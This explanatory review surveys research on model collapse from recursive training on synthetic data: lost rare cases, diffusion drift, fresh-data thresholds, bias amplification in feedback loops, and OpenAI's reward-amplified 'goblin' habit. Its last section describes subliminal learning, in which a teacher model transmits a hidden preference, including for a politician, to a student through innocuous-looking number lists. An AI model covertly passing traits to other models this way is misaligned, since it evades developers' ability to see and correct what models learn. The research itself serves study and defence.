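Much of the concern about collapse in 2024 involved scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grow. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to these patterns when the data come from a model whose output lacks rare cases.

Their simplest learner memorises the answer to every question it has seen and fails on all others. The i-th most common question occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−β, a pattern close to that of words in natural language. If the generator produces only the k most common questions, the learner's error on real questions after T synthetic examples is roughly

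E ≈ T^−(β−1)/β + k^−(β−1)

The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second doesn't. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing questions make up about 2.4 percent of real ones. The learner improves until it has seen about 32,000 examples and then levels off, because more synthetic examples would not teach it the missing answers. A generator loses the tail even if nobody cuts it off deliberately, since one trained on T_0 real examples covers only about the T_0^(1/β) most common questions. The second term grows in proportion to the number of such generations.

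Dohmatob and colleagues found the same levelling-off in a small neural network trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A network trained on another network's answers did not learn some of the divisors that a network trained on clean data had learned. They also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, using the first 96 tokens of each as a prompt and training only on the last 32. The first round of generated data was still useful, but the second was much less so. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.9 and ignored the least likely tokens, so this experiment, like the one with beam search, combines finite samples with biased sampling.

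In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved that when as little as 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportions can stop improving a model. They studied linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Real labels use weights w, and synthetic labels use slightly wrong weights w + δ. If a share p of the data is synthetic, a model with unlimited data learns the weighted average, w + pδ. Its squared error is therefore proportional to p²δ², which does not shrink as the dataset grows.

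The word "strong" describes how persistent this error is, not how large. At p = 0.01, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and at p = 0.5 it is a quarter. A developer would notice the limit only once other errors were smaller than it. The result follows from the paper's definition of synthetic data as any data from a distribution that differs from the real one. Human labellers who made the same consistent mistake would produce the same limit, and the proof does not require repeated generations. In *A Tale of Tails*, by contrast, the simplest learner eventually overcomes the limit if a small share of its data is real, because the synthetic data in that paper lack some answers but contain no wrong ones.

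Poor synthetic data generally harmed larger models more than smaller ones, although the paper's theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on short children's stories supported the theory.

### Diffusion models drift even with perfect training

Diffusion models, which include many image generators, learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The last steps are numerically unstable, so the software usually stops slightly early and leaves a trace of noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that stopping early is enough to cause drift over generations, even if each model learns its training distribution perfectly and has unlimited data.

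Each generation trains on the previous one's slightly noisy output and adds a little more noise. Suppose the real data form two narrow peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each generation stops 0.1 units of diffusion time early. With no real data after the first generation, the formulas of Khelifa and colleagues imply that the two peaks have merged into one by the sixteenth. In the long run, the structure of the data disappears and the output approaches pure noise with a variance of 1. The variance therefore falls from 4.25 to 1, rather than to zero as in the bell-curve example. Data that started with a variance of 1 would keep it throughout, so a test for shrinking variance could miss this kind of collapse.

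If a share α of each generation's data is fresh, the process settles at a fixed mixture of data that have passed through the loop once, twice, three times and so on. The mixture preserves coarse features much better than fine ones. For a feature of order m, where higher orders describe finer structure, the surviving fraction is

α·e^(−m·t/2) / (1 − (1 − α)·e^(−m·t/2))

where t is the time at which sampling stops. With 10 percent fresh data and t = 0.01, the loop keeps 91 percent of a feature of order 2, 49 percent at order 20, and 5.5 percent at order 200. A single pass would have kept 99, 90 and 37 percent. In theory, stopping a little later in each successive generation removes the accumulated effect.

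Khelifa and colleagues also trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for eight generations. The models moved towards the predicted limit, and did so faster when more of the data was fresh. They lost fine visual detail, most of all when little of the data was fresh. The researchers attribute this loss to smoothing by the imperfectly trained network. It is not evidence for the early-stopping mechanism, because that mechanism leaves noise behind, which adds fine-grained variation to an image. So ordinary training errors still matter in practice, alongside the error that the theory isolates.

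### Forecasting which rare cases will go

The work described so far explains why rare cases disappear but gives little idea of how likely a particular one is to disappear within, say, six generations. A developer could estimate this by running the whole process hundreds of times, but that would take a great deal of compute. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) propose a method that needs less. They train many models for one generation each, from training sets containing different numbers of rare examples, and record how many rare examples each model produces. From this they calculate the probability of moving from any count to any other in one generation, then chain those probabilities over six generations.

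The researchers tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. Each generation trained on 128 images, some fresh and the rest from the previous model. They counted a run as a failure if the share of typical bags, those a classifier recognised most confidently, ended below half its original level. In some runs they added random noise to the compressed codes from which the model generated its images. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed when bags made up 20 percent of the real data.

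| Fresh images out of 128 | Noise added | Observed failures (%) | Forecast (%) | Forecast if models copied their data's proportions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| 72 | No | 8.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4 | 34.6 | 21.0 |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8 | 10.3 | 4.7 |

The last column gives the failures expected if each model behaved much like the frequency table, which reproduces whatever proportions it is given. That is only about half the number that occurred without noise. At least in this small experiment, the network's own errors mattered about as much as chance in the sampling.

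With 72 fresh images and added noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six generations, but typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. A simple count of bags would not have shown this decline, because the noise made some T-shirts look enough like bags to be counted as bags, while it made typical bags look more like odd ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ten kinds of generative model on a simple two-dimensional problem. For nine of them, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler called DDIM, it was off by 16.4 points. That model produced more outliers every generation, and by the sixth they made up 47 percent of its output in the rare region. A forecast built from single generations could not account for this build-up. The method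 also needs new measurements for each kind of disturbance. With measurements taken without noise, it predicted a failure risk of 8.8 percent when the true figure was 35.4 percent. Someone also has to choose the rare class in advance, so the method gives no warning about other rare cases.

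## How much fresh data does it take to prevent model collapse?

Researchers disagree about how much fresh data a training loop needs, partly because they define collapse differently. In the simplest mathematical models, any constant share of fresh data eventually removes an error, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough. But this can take anywhere from a few dozen rounds to billions, and some loops collapse even with plenty of fresh data.

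### Eight meanings of one term

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define collapse by the average error on real data, which rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit over the generations. Four define it by the model's output, in which variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of the data vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or things appear that the real data would never contain. The eighth defines it as a change in the scaling law, so that extra data helps less than before.

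These differences have led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on a pool to which they added synthetic images every generation. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the FID had risen, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, writing in 2024, took the same graph as evidence that adding to the pool avoids collapse, because the FID had stopped rising.

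Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper. The language model's perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which is a real but bounded loss. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so is not neutral here.

### Replacing data and accumulating them

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the replace and accumulate regimes in experiments, and Joshua Kazdan and colleagues soon followed with proofs for bell curves. Error grew without limit when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but levelled off when the data accumulated.

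The mean of a bell curve with variance 1 shows why. In the replace regime, the sampling variance of 1/n from each batch of n examples adds up to T/n after T generations, as before. In the accumulate regime, the batch at round t makes up only one t-th of the pool. It moves the pooled mean by one t-th of its own error, which adds 1/(t²n) to the variance. The total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)/n = (π²/6)/n ≈ 1.64/n

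Even after endless generations with no new real data, the expected squared error is only 64 percent larger than the first model's.

The spread of the data also survives. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates Kazdan and colleagues' result that the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value. For n = 100 this is 98.4 percent, compared with about 36 percent in a typical replace run after 100 generations.

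Accumulation makes the training set grow every round, so each round of training takes more compute. A less demanding version keeps the whole pool but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. In the experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues review, the error also appeared to level off under this version, though nobody had proved that it must.

### The criterion for fresh data

Accumulation limits how much new error enters the loop, but it cannot remove an error that the first model already had. That takes fresh data. Hardt works out how much for a language model with unlimited samples. Let f_t be the fresh share of the training data in round t, and let the rest be the latest model's output. If P* is the true distribution and P_t the current model, the next model is the mixture

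P_{t+1} = f_t·P* + (1 − f_t)·P_t

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P_{t+1} − P* = (1 − f_t)·(P_t − P*)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by the synthetic share, which gives the same product as Zenil's formula. When the fresh share f is small, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so the logarithm of the product is roughly minus the sum of the fresh shares. The error goes to zero if and only if those shares add up to infinity or one round uses only fresh data. At a constant fresh share of 10 percent, 0.9^t of the initial error remains after t rounds, or about a tenth after 22 rounds.

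The same 10 percent works far more slowly in a pool that keeps everything. Suppose each round adds r fresh examples and g synthetic ones, and the pool then has N_{t+1} examples. The current model already matches the pool, so its output leaves the pool's proportions unchanged. Only the fresh examples alter them, and the error shrinks by the factor 1 − r/N_{t+1}. Since the pool grows by r + g each round, r/N_{t+1} is roughly f/t, where f = r/(r + g). These terms add up to about f·ln t, which leaves an error proportional to

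e^(−f·ln t) = t^(−f)

With f = 0.1, halving the error takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many rounds.

The table below combines this calculation with the one for sampling noise. The pool starts with one batch, and every round adds another of the same size. The middle columns show how much of a mistake in the starting data remains. The last column assumes that the starting data were real and gives the expected squared error of the mean from sampling alone, as a multiple of the error from one real batch.

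| Training data | Fresh share | Mistake left after 22 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Sampling error after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Latest output plus fresh data | 10% | 10% | almost 0 | 5.3 |
| Whole pool | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Whole pool | 10% | 76% | 52% | 0.5 |

A pool of training data gains and loses errors slowly, so a developer with clean data has good reason to keep it. A developer who finds a systematic mistake in the pool would do better to delete the bad data than to wait for fresh data to dilute it.

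The slow rate also depends on the batches staying the same size. If the pool doubles every round, each new batch makes up half of the enlarged pool. If 10 percent of each batch is fresh, the error then falls by 5 percent a round and halves in about 14 rounds.

### Finite samples and the halfway mark

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that the criterion also holds with finite samples, for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Their loop starts with real data. Each new sample then comes either from the true distribution or from the current model, nobody records which, and the next model fits the whole pool. The estimated mean and covariance converge to the true values exactly when

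Σ f_t·n_t/N_{t+1} = ∞

where n_t is the size of the new batch. Each term is the share of the pool that is both new and real. With batches of constant size, a fresh share that falls like 1/ln t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. With no fresh data at all, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

The speed of convergence changes when more than half of each batch is synthetic. For a constant fresh share f and a pool of N samples, the expected squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to

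- 1/N if f is above one half,
- (ln N)/N if f is exactly one half,
- N^(−2f) if f is below one half.

Sampling noise contributes a squared error that falls like 1/N, and early errors contribute one that falls like N^(−2f). The total falls at the slower of these two rates. With 10 percent fresh data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much, in agreement with Hardt. With 1 percent, halving the squared error takes about 10^15 times as much.

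Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, found the same threshold of one half without assuming a bell curve. They also proved that when nearly all the new data are synthetic, giving extra weight to the first batch, which is entirely real, leads to lower error than equal weighting.

A loop that will eventually converge can get worse first. Turgeman and Tirer calculate the size of this effect for a pool that starts with 20 real samples and gains 10 samples each round. If 90 percent of the new data are synthetic, the squared error rises by 25 percent before it falls. If 99 percent are synthetic, it rises by 62 percent. A few rounds of rising error are therefore weak evidence that a loop will collapse.

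They also tested the theory by training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They trained the first model on 5,000 real images. In each of the next eight rounds, they added 5,000 images to the training pool, combining unused real images and the latest model's output in a fixed ratio. The first model's FID was 33.8. The table gives the results after the ninth round, with the FID of a model trained only on the pool's real images for comparison.

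| Synthetic share of new images | Real images in the pool | FID, whole pool | FID, real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The order of the results fits the theory, and so does the finding that failing to separate real from synthetic images did more harm at 75 percent. But the theory also predicts slow, continuing progress at 75 percent, and the model stopped improving by the third round, at an FID of about 27. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible. From the fourth round on, they also trained the 75 percent models differently, starting each from the previous one instead of from scratch. The experiment used a single random seed.

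### Models that change too abruptly

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the guarantees for accumulation beyond bell curves, which are unusually well behaved. It examines maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Minimising a language model's average loss does the same thing. The training loop starts with n real samples and adds n samples from the latest model each round, with no new real data. If probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and some other standard conditions hold, the error in the parameters is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√n. This bound does not grow with the number of rounds, but n must be larger than a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

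Without smoothness, a good first model can lead to a bad second one. In one of their examples, the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The family of models also allows some probability between 2 and 3, including a spike that becomes very tall and narrow as that probability grows. The best fit to n real samples puts only about 1/(4n) of its probability there, so the first model is almost perfect. But when it generates n samples, the chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3 stays above a fixed level, however large n is. Placing the spike on that sample then raises the likelihood so much that the best fit moves a substantial share of its probability into that range, where there are no real data.

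In another example, a single family of models collapses at every sample size n, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and doubt that models can collapse so quickly without being extremely sensitive to their parameters. The examples show that accumulation is not always safe, but they give little reason to expect such collapse in neural networks, which mostly satisfy the smoothness conditions at least approximately.

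### Majority votes

Classifiers can fail even when every round brings fresh data, because a classifier that gives one answer per case follows the majority of its labels and ignores a correct minority. The mixture formula above describes a model that reproduces the proportions in its data, so a correct minority of labels still has some influence.

Amin and colleagues construct an example with a rare case that has probability 1/n. The first training set has n examples and misses this case about 37 percent of the time, so the classifier has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, the synthetic labels it produces in later rounds repeat the mistake, while the remaining new labels are correct. When more than half of the new labels are synthetic, the wrong labels may permanently outnumber the correct ones. The standard random-walk formula gives this a probability of 2s − 1, where s is the synthetic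 share, which is 20 percent when s is 0.6 and 80 percent when s is 0.9. The total error is small because the case is rare, but no amount of further data is sure to remove it.

A different training method avoids the problem by collecting the new labels that contradict the previous classifier. Synthetic labels always match that classifier's answers, so any label that contradicts it must be real. The developer can use these labels to learn where the classifier is wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that the error then falls roughly as 1/√t for any synthetic share below 100 percent. They assume that real labels contain no mistakes, and that the developer still has the previous classifier and knows the synthetic share.

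### Selection and temperature

The guarantees for accumulation also assume that synthetic data are drawn at random from the model. That assumption fails if people keep only the best outputs. Qiao and colleagues analyze a case in which each round adds only the synthetic samples closest to a preferred target. They prove that the pool's mean moves to that target and its variance falls to zero, even though the original real data stay in the pool.

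To see how quickly this can happen, take an invented example in which the model is a bell curve and the filter keeps the half of its samples nearest the mean. Those samples have 14 percent of the model's variance. At round t the new batch makes up 1/t of the pool, so it lowers the pool's variance by a factor of about 1 − 0.86/t. The variance then falls roughly as t^(−0.86), to 14 percent of the original after 10 rounds and 2 percent after 100.

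Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks that cannot share records. A hospital that sees few patients with a certain disease might reject realistic synthetic records of it because they don't resemble its own. The researchers propose that institutions build a joint reference without exchanging raw data, and report that this reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

A low sampling temperature has a similar effect. Suppose people give a rare answer 10 percent of the time and a common one 90 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so a model that has learned the correct rates produces the rare answer only 1.2 percent of the time. If half of each round's training data is fresh and the rest is the model's latest output, the rare answer settles at 5.1 percent of the training data. With 10 percent fresh data, it settles at 1.0 percent. Fresh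 data stops the decline here but does not restore the original 10 percent rate, because sampling distorts the rates again in every round.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees such a loop will settle near a stable mixture. The ratio is higher than an earlier analysis implied. That analysis used ordinary distance, which makes two distributions spread over many outcomes look close even if they have no outcome in common. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest outcome gets rarer. For 1,000 equally common outcomes at a temperature of 1, the guarantee requires about two million human examples for every synthetic one.

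That amount is enough, but a loop may need far less. Sampling at a temperature of 1 causes no distortion, and by Hardt's formula any constant share of fresh data removes the error if samples are unlimited. Marchi and colleagues' result is better evidence that rare outcomes are hard to protect than that developers need human data in that proportion.

### Models that train on each other

Most of this theory follows one model and its successors, but text on the web comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents a system of many models as a network, with an arrow from each model to the models that train on its output. The paper defines collapse as the case where the ratio of a model's error to the error from training on the same amount of real data grows without bound.

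Suppose models A, B and C train only on each other's latest output, while D trains on real data and some output from C. A, B and C drift without limit because no real data reach them. D also collapses, even if only 1 percent of its data comes from C. It picks up about 1 percent of C's drift each round, and that amount also grows without limit. Keeping the share at 1 percent does delay the damage considerably, because D's squared error is then only one ten-thousandth of C's.

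A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse. Wu and colleagues call a source stable if it supplies real data or is a model that no longer retrains. In their analysis, a model collapses exactly when some of its data come, directly or through other models, from a retraining model that receives no data from a stable source, even indirectly. In one of their networks, four models learn from a fixed fifth one and none collapses. If the fifth starts retraining on the output of one of the others, that single change makes all five collapse, even though one of them also receives real data.

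The proofs cover linear regression and, with large samples, a broad class of other estimators. They assume that each round uses newly generated data, as in the replace regime. Large developers can draw on decades of human text, so a group of their models is unlikely to have no real data. Such a group is easier to imagine in a narrow field where small models train mainly on each other's output.

### Verifying and detecting synthetic data

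Whether filtering helps depends on what the filter selects for. A filter that favours typical output removes variety, as in the bell curve example, but one that favours correct output can replace fresh data. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and a checker accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones, training on the accepted answers raises accuracy to 87.5 percent after one round, 95.5 percent after two and 98.4 percent after three. If the checker accepted a particular mistake more often than the right answer, the same process would make that mistake more common. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even a little feedback based on the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse.

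A developer who has no checker can try to identify synthetic data and remove them. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that perfect detection would improve the effective sample size by at most a constant factor if most new data are real, but by a factor that keeps growing with the pool if most are synthetic. In their simulation with 90 percent synthetic data, a pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 real ones but gave an estimate of the mean only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. Perfect detection would have improved the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

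Actual detectors fall well short of this. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening a whole body of text before training. The method measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly frequencies drop from common phrases to rare ones, and how closely three small language models' estimates of the text's predictability match. It then compares these measurements with those for text that people wrote before generative models became common. A simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and better calibration brought the rate close to the target.

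There is still no evidence that such screening improves a model. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy that removing the synthetic text could have repaired. They did find a risk in removing more text than was synthetic. Their experiments were small and used text only one generation removed from human writing, so they provide little evidence about repeated training.

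### What this implies for models trained on the web

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that large commercial models are trained in a way that resembles accumulation much more than replacement. Older human text remains on the internet after a model is trained, and developers already hold large collections of it. They have also improved their filters and used more data over time. Meta, for example, trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, although they expect models to lose some rare material.

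They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the table of word frequencies. The expected number of generations until only one item remains is proportional to the number of training examples times the entropy of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare items, however, can disappear within a few generations.

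It is harder to say how close the web is to the halfway mark. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which put ChatGPT's output at about a thousandth of all the words people produce. That figure is nearly three years old, and it counts private conversations as well as published text. The relevant number for the theory is the synthetic share of new training data after filtering. At 10 percent, the squared error would still fall at the same rate as with purely real data, but at 90 percent, new data would correct old errors very slowly unless developers could separate the real from the synthetic or verify what they kept.

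Even with a reliable estimate of that share, we would not know how much today's models are losing. The formulas with the halfway mark treat synthetic text as a random sample of a model's output. Careful checking makes the synthetic text actually used in training better than a random sample, while low temperatures and people's preference for typical output make it less varied. Average scores can also rise steadily while models lose some rare material, because larger models and better filters can more than offset that loss in the average.

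## How do biases and habits spread from one model to the next?

Rising average scores can hide the growth of a particular error or habit, as well as the loss of rare material. The error or habit can become more common from one model to the next even as the models improve overall, because each output that contains it may look acceptable on its own.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

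Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

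The instruction explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had made no difference to the score, the figure would be about half.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as mentions increased with the instruction, they also increased without it by nearly the same proportion, though from a lower level.

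OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as training data then strengthened its habit of using creature metaphors. The reward makes these metaphors more common in the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate them, so it uses the metaphors more readily even where the reward doesn't apply. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

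In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent.

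OpenAI measured the concentration in one personality, the higher scores, the parallel rise without the instruction, and the creature words in the fine-tuning data, but it inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training and that recycled answers had reinforced it. It reports no training run that left out only the recycled answers, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

### Top answers and samples

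A feedback loop can amplify a bias even if the model is never rewarded for it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a model that tags photographs. Some users accept the model's tags when they post pictures online, and its developer later trains the next version on pictures from the web, including those tags.

Suppose people have tagged 100 photographs of health workers, 60 as nurses and 40 as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model trained on these tags that always gives its top answer will tag every photograph "nurse" and be right 60 percent of the time. If it tags another 100 photographs, the combined pool will have 160 nurse tags out of 200, or 80 percent. A model that instead samples its answers, with a 0.6 probability of "nurse", will add about 60 nurse tags and keep the share at about 60 percent.

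The table continues the example, with 100 new photographs each round and people who go on tagging 60 percent of theirs as nurses.

| Who tags the new photographs | Nurse tags after 1 round (%) | After 2 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, top answer | 80 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Half people, half model's top answer | 70 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| Model, sampled answer | 60 on average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

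Sampling answers in 60/40 proportion is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always giving the more common answer. A developer who chooses by accuracy will therefore pick the model that distorts the data. Sampling avoids pushing the data in one direction, but it doesn't prevent rare items from being lost by chance over the generations.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if its models show nearly the same bias as whatever data they were trained on. Suppose the difference is at most δ, and each round adds m labels from people and k from the current model. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, they prove that no later model's bias differs from that of the human labels by more than

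δ·(m + k)/m

A loop with a constant bias of δ settles at this level, δ/(1 − a), where a is now the model's share of new labels, k/(m + k). A model that exaggerates by 3 percentage points can end up at most 6 points off if people supply half of the new labels, and at most 15 points off if they supply a fifth.

In one experiment, image classifiers trained for 90 rounds on a pool that grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000, half of them of dogs. When models supplied 80 percent of the new labels, the extra data raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs also rose by 0.8 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this small bias.

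To explain why these classifiers were stable even though they always gave their top answer, Taori and Hashimoto draw on a conjecture that a network which fits its training data exactly behaves much like a sampler. It gives each ambiguous picture one label, but across many similar pictures its labels reproduce the mix of labels in its training data.

Results were far worse on a task of labelling people and their activities. For mostly female activities, 70 percent of the original labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when models made most of the labels and 95 percent when they made half. Predictions for mostly male activities shifted towards men, so a total across all activities could have hidden much of the change.

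Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own continuations of web text. Human continuations contained 0.1 quotation marks on average, and an excess was a sign of repetitive output. With beam search, which favours the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds of fine-tuning. With top-p sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Overfitting the beam-search model to make it behave more like a sampler reduced the final figure to 0.8, but the overfitted model was less coherent and repeated more of its training text.

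### A preference passed on through numbers

Goblins and nurse tags are visible in the data, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs.

In their main experiment, the teacher was a language model told in its instructions that it loved owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that was not a properly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This student never saw the instructions or the word "owl", but when asked for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference did not transfer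 when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per student. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, to rule out the possibility that training on numbers alone changes a model's preferences. The effect could be very large. When the instruction named Donald Trump instead of an animal, a Qwen student mentioned him in about 78 percent of its replies to a question about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.

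### Why the starting parameters matter

Cloud and colleagues attributed the failure across base models to the teacher and student starting from different parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 1. Its output on some task is 2u + v, which starts at 3, and its output on unrelated data is u + 3v, which starts at 4. Training the teacher to raise its task output moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on that output, say to u = 1.2 and v = 1.1. The task output rises to 3.5 and the unrelated output to 4.5.

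The student starts with the same parameters and trains only to raise its unrelated output from 4 to 4.5. This raises u to 1.05 and v to 1.15, with v moving three times as far as u. The student's task output is now 2 × 1.05 + 1.15 = 3.25, so it has made half the teacher's gain without training on the task.

In general, let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the unrelated outputs respond to each parameter. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, and the student's first step under a squared-error loss is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

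Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher. This requires both networks to have the same J, which they do if they start from the same parameters. In a different network, the unrelated output might be 6 + u − 3v, which also starts at 4. Raising it to 4.5 moves the parameters to 1.05 and 0.85, and the task output falls to 2.95.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher has some extra outputs that play no part in the classification, and the student trains only to match those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognises real digits much better than chance. The guarantee is exact only for a single small training step, and it weakens as training continues and the two networks become less similar.

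*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account for language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The instruction to love an animal has much the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. The vector also slightly alters the numbers that the teacher writes, and training on those numbers gives the student a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues cancelled this vector in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The vector's effect on the written numbers is specific to each model, which would explain why a different model does not pick up the preference.

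### How general is the effect?

A shared start helps but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia, a family of small open models, and the last pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

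| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same start, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different start, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different start and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

All of these counts were far above chance, although transfer between different models was usually weak. The strongest cases of transfer in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In OLMo, sharing the teacher's starting weights helped transfer no more than sharing its original training text.

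The effect also varies widely between models and traits. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They found no transfer when they trained all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues found some, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

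Nief and colleagues also found a more serious limit: a preference acquired in one setting may appear much less often in another. A Qwen student trained with the model's default opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of replies when tested with that instruction, but in only 12.9 percent when tested without it.

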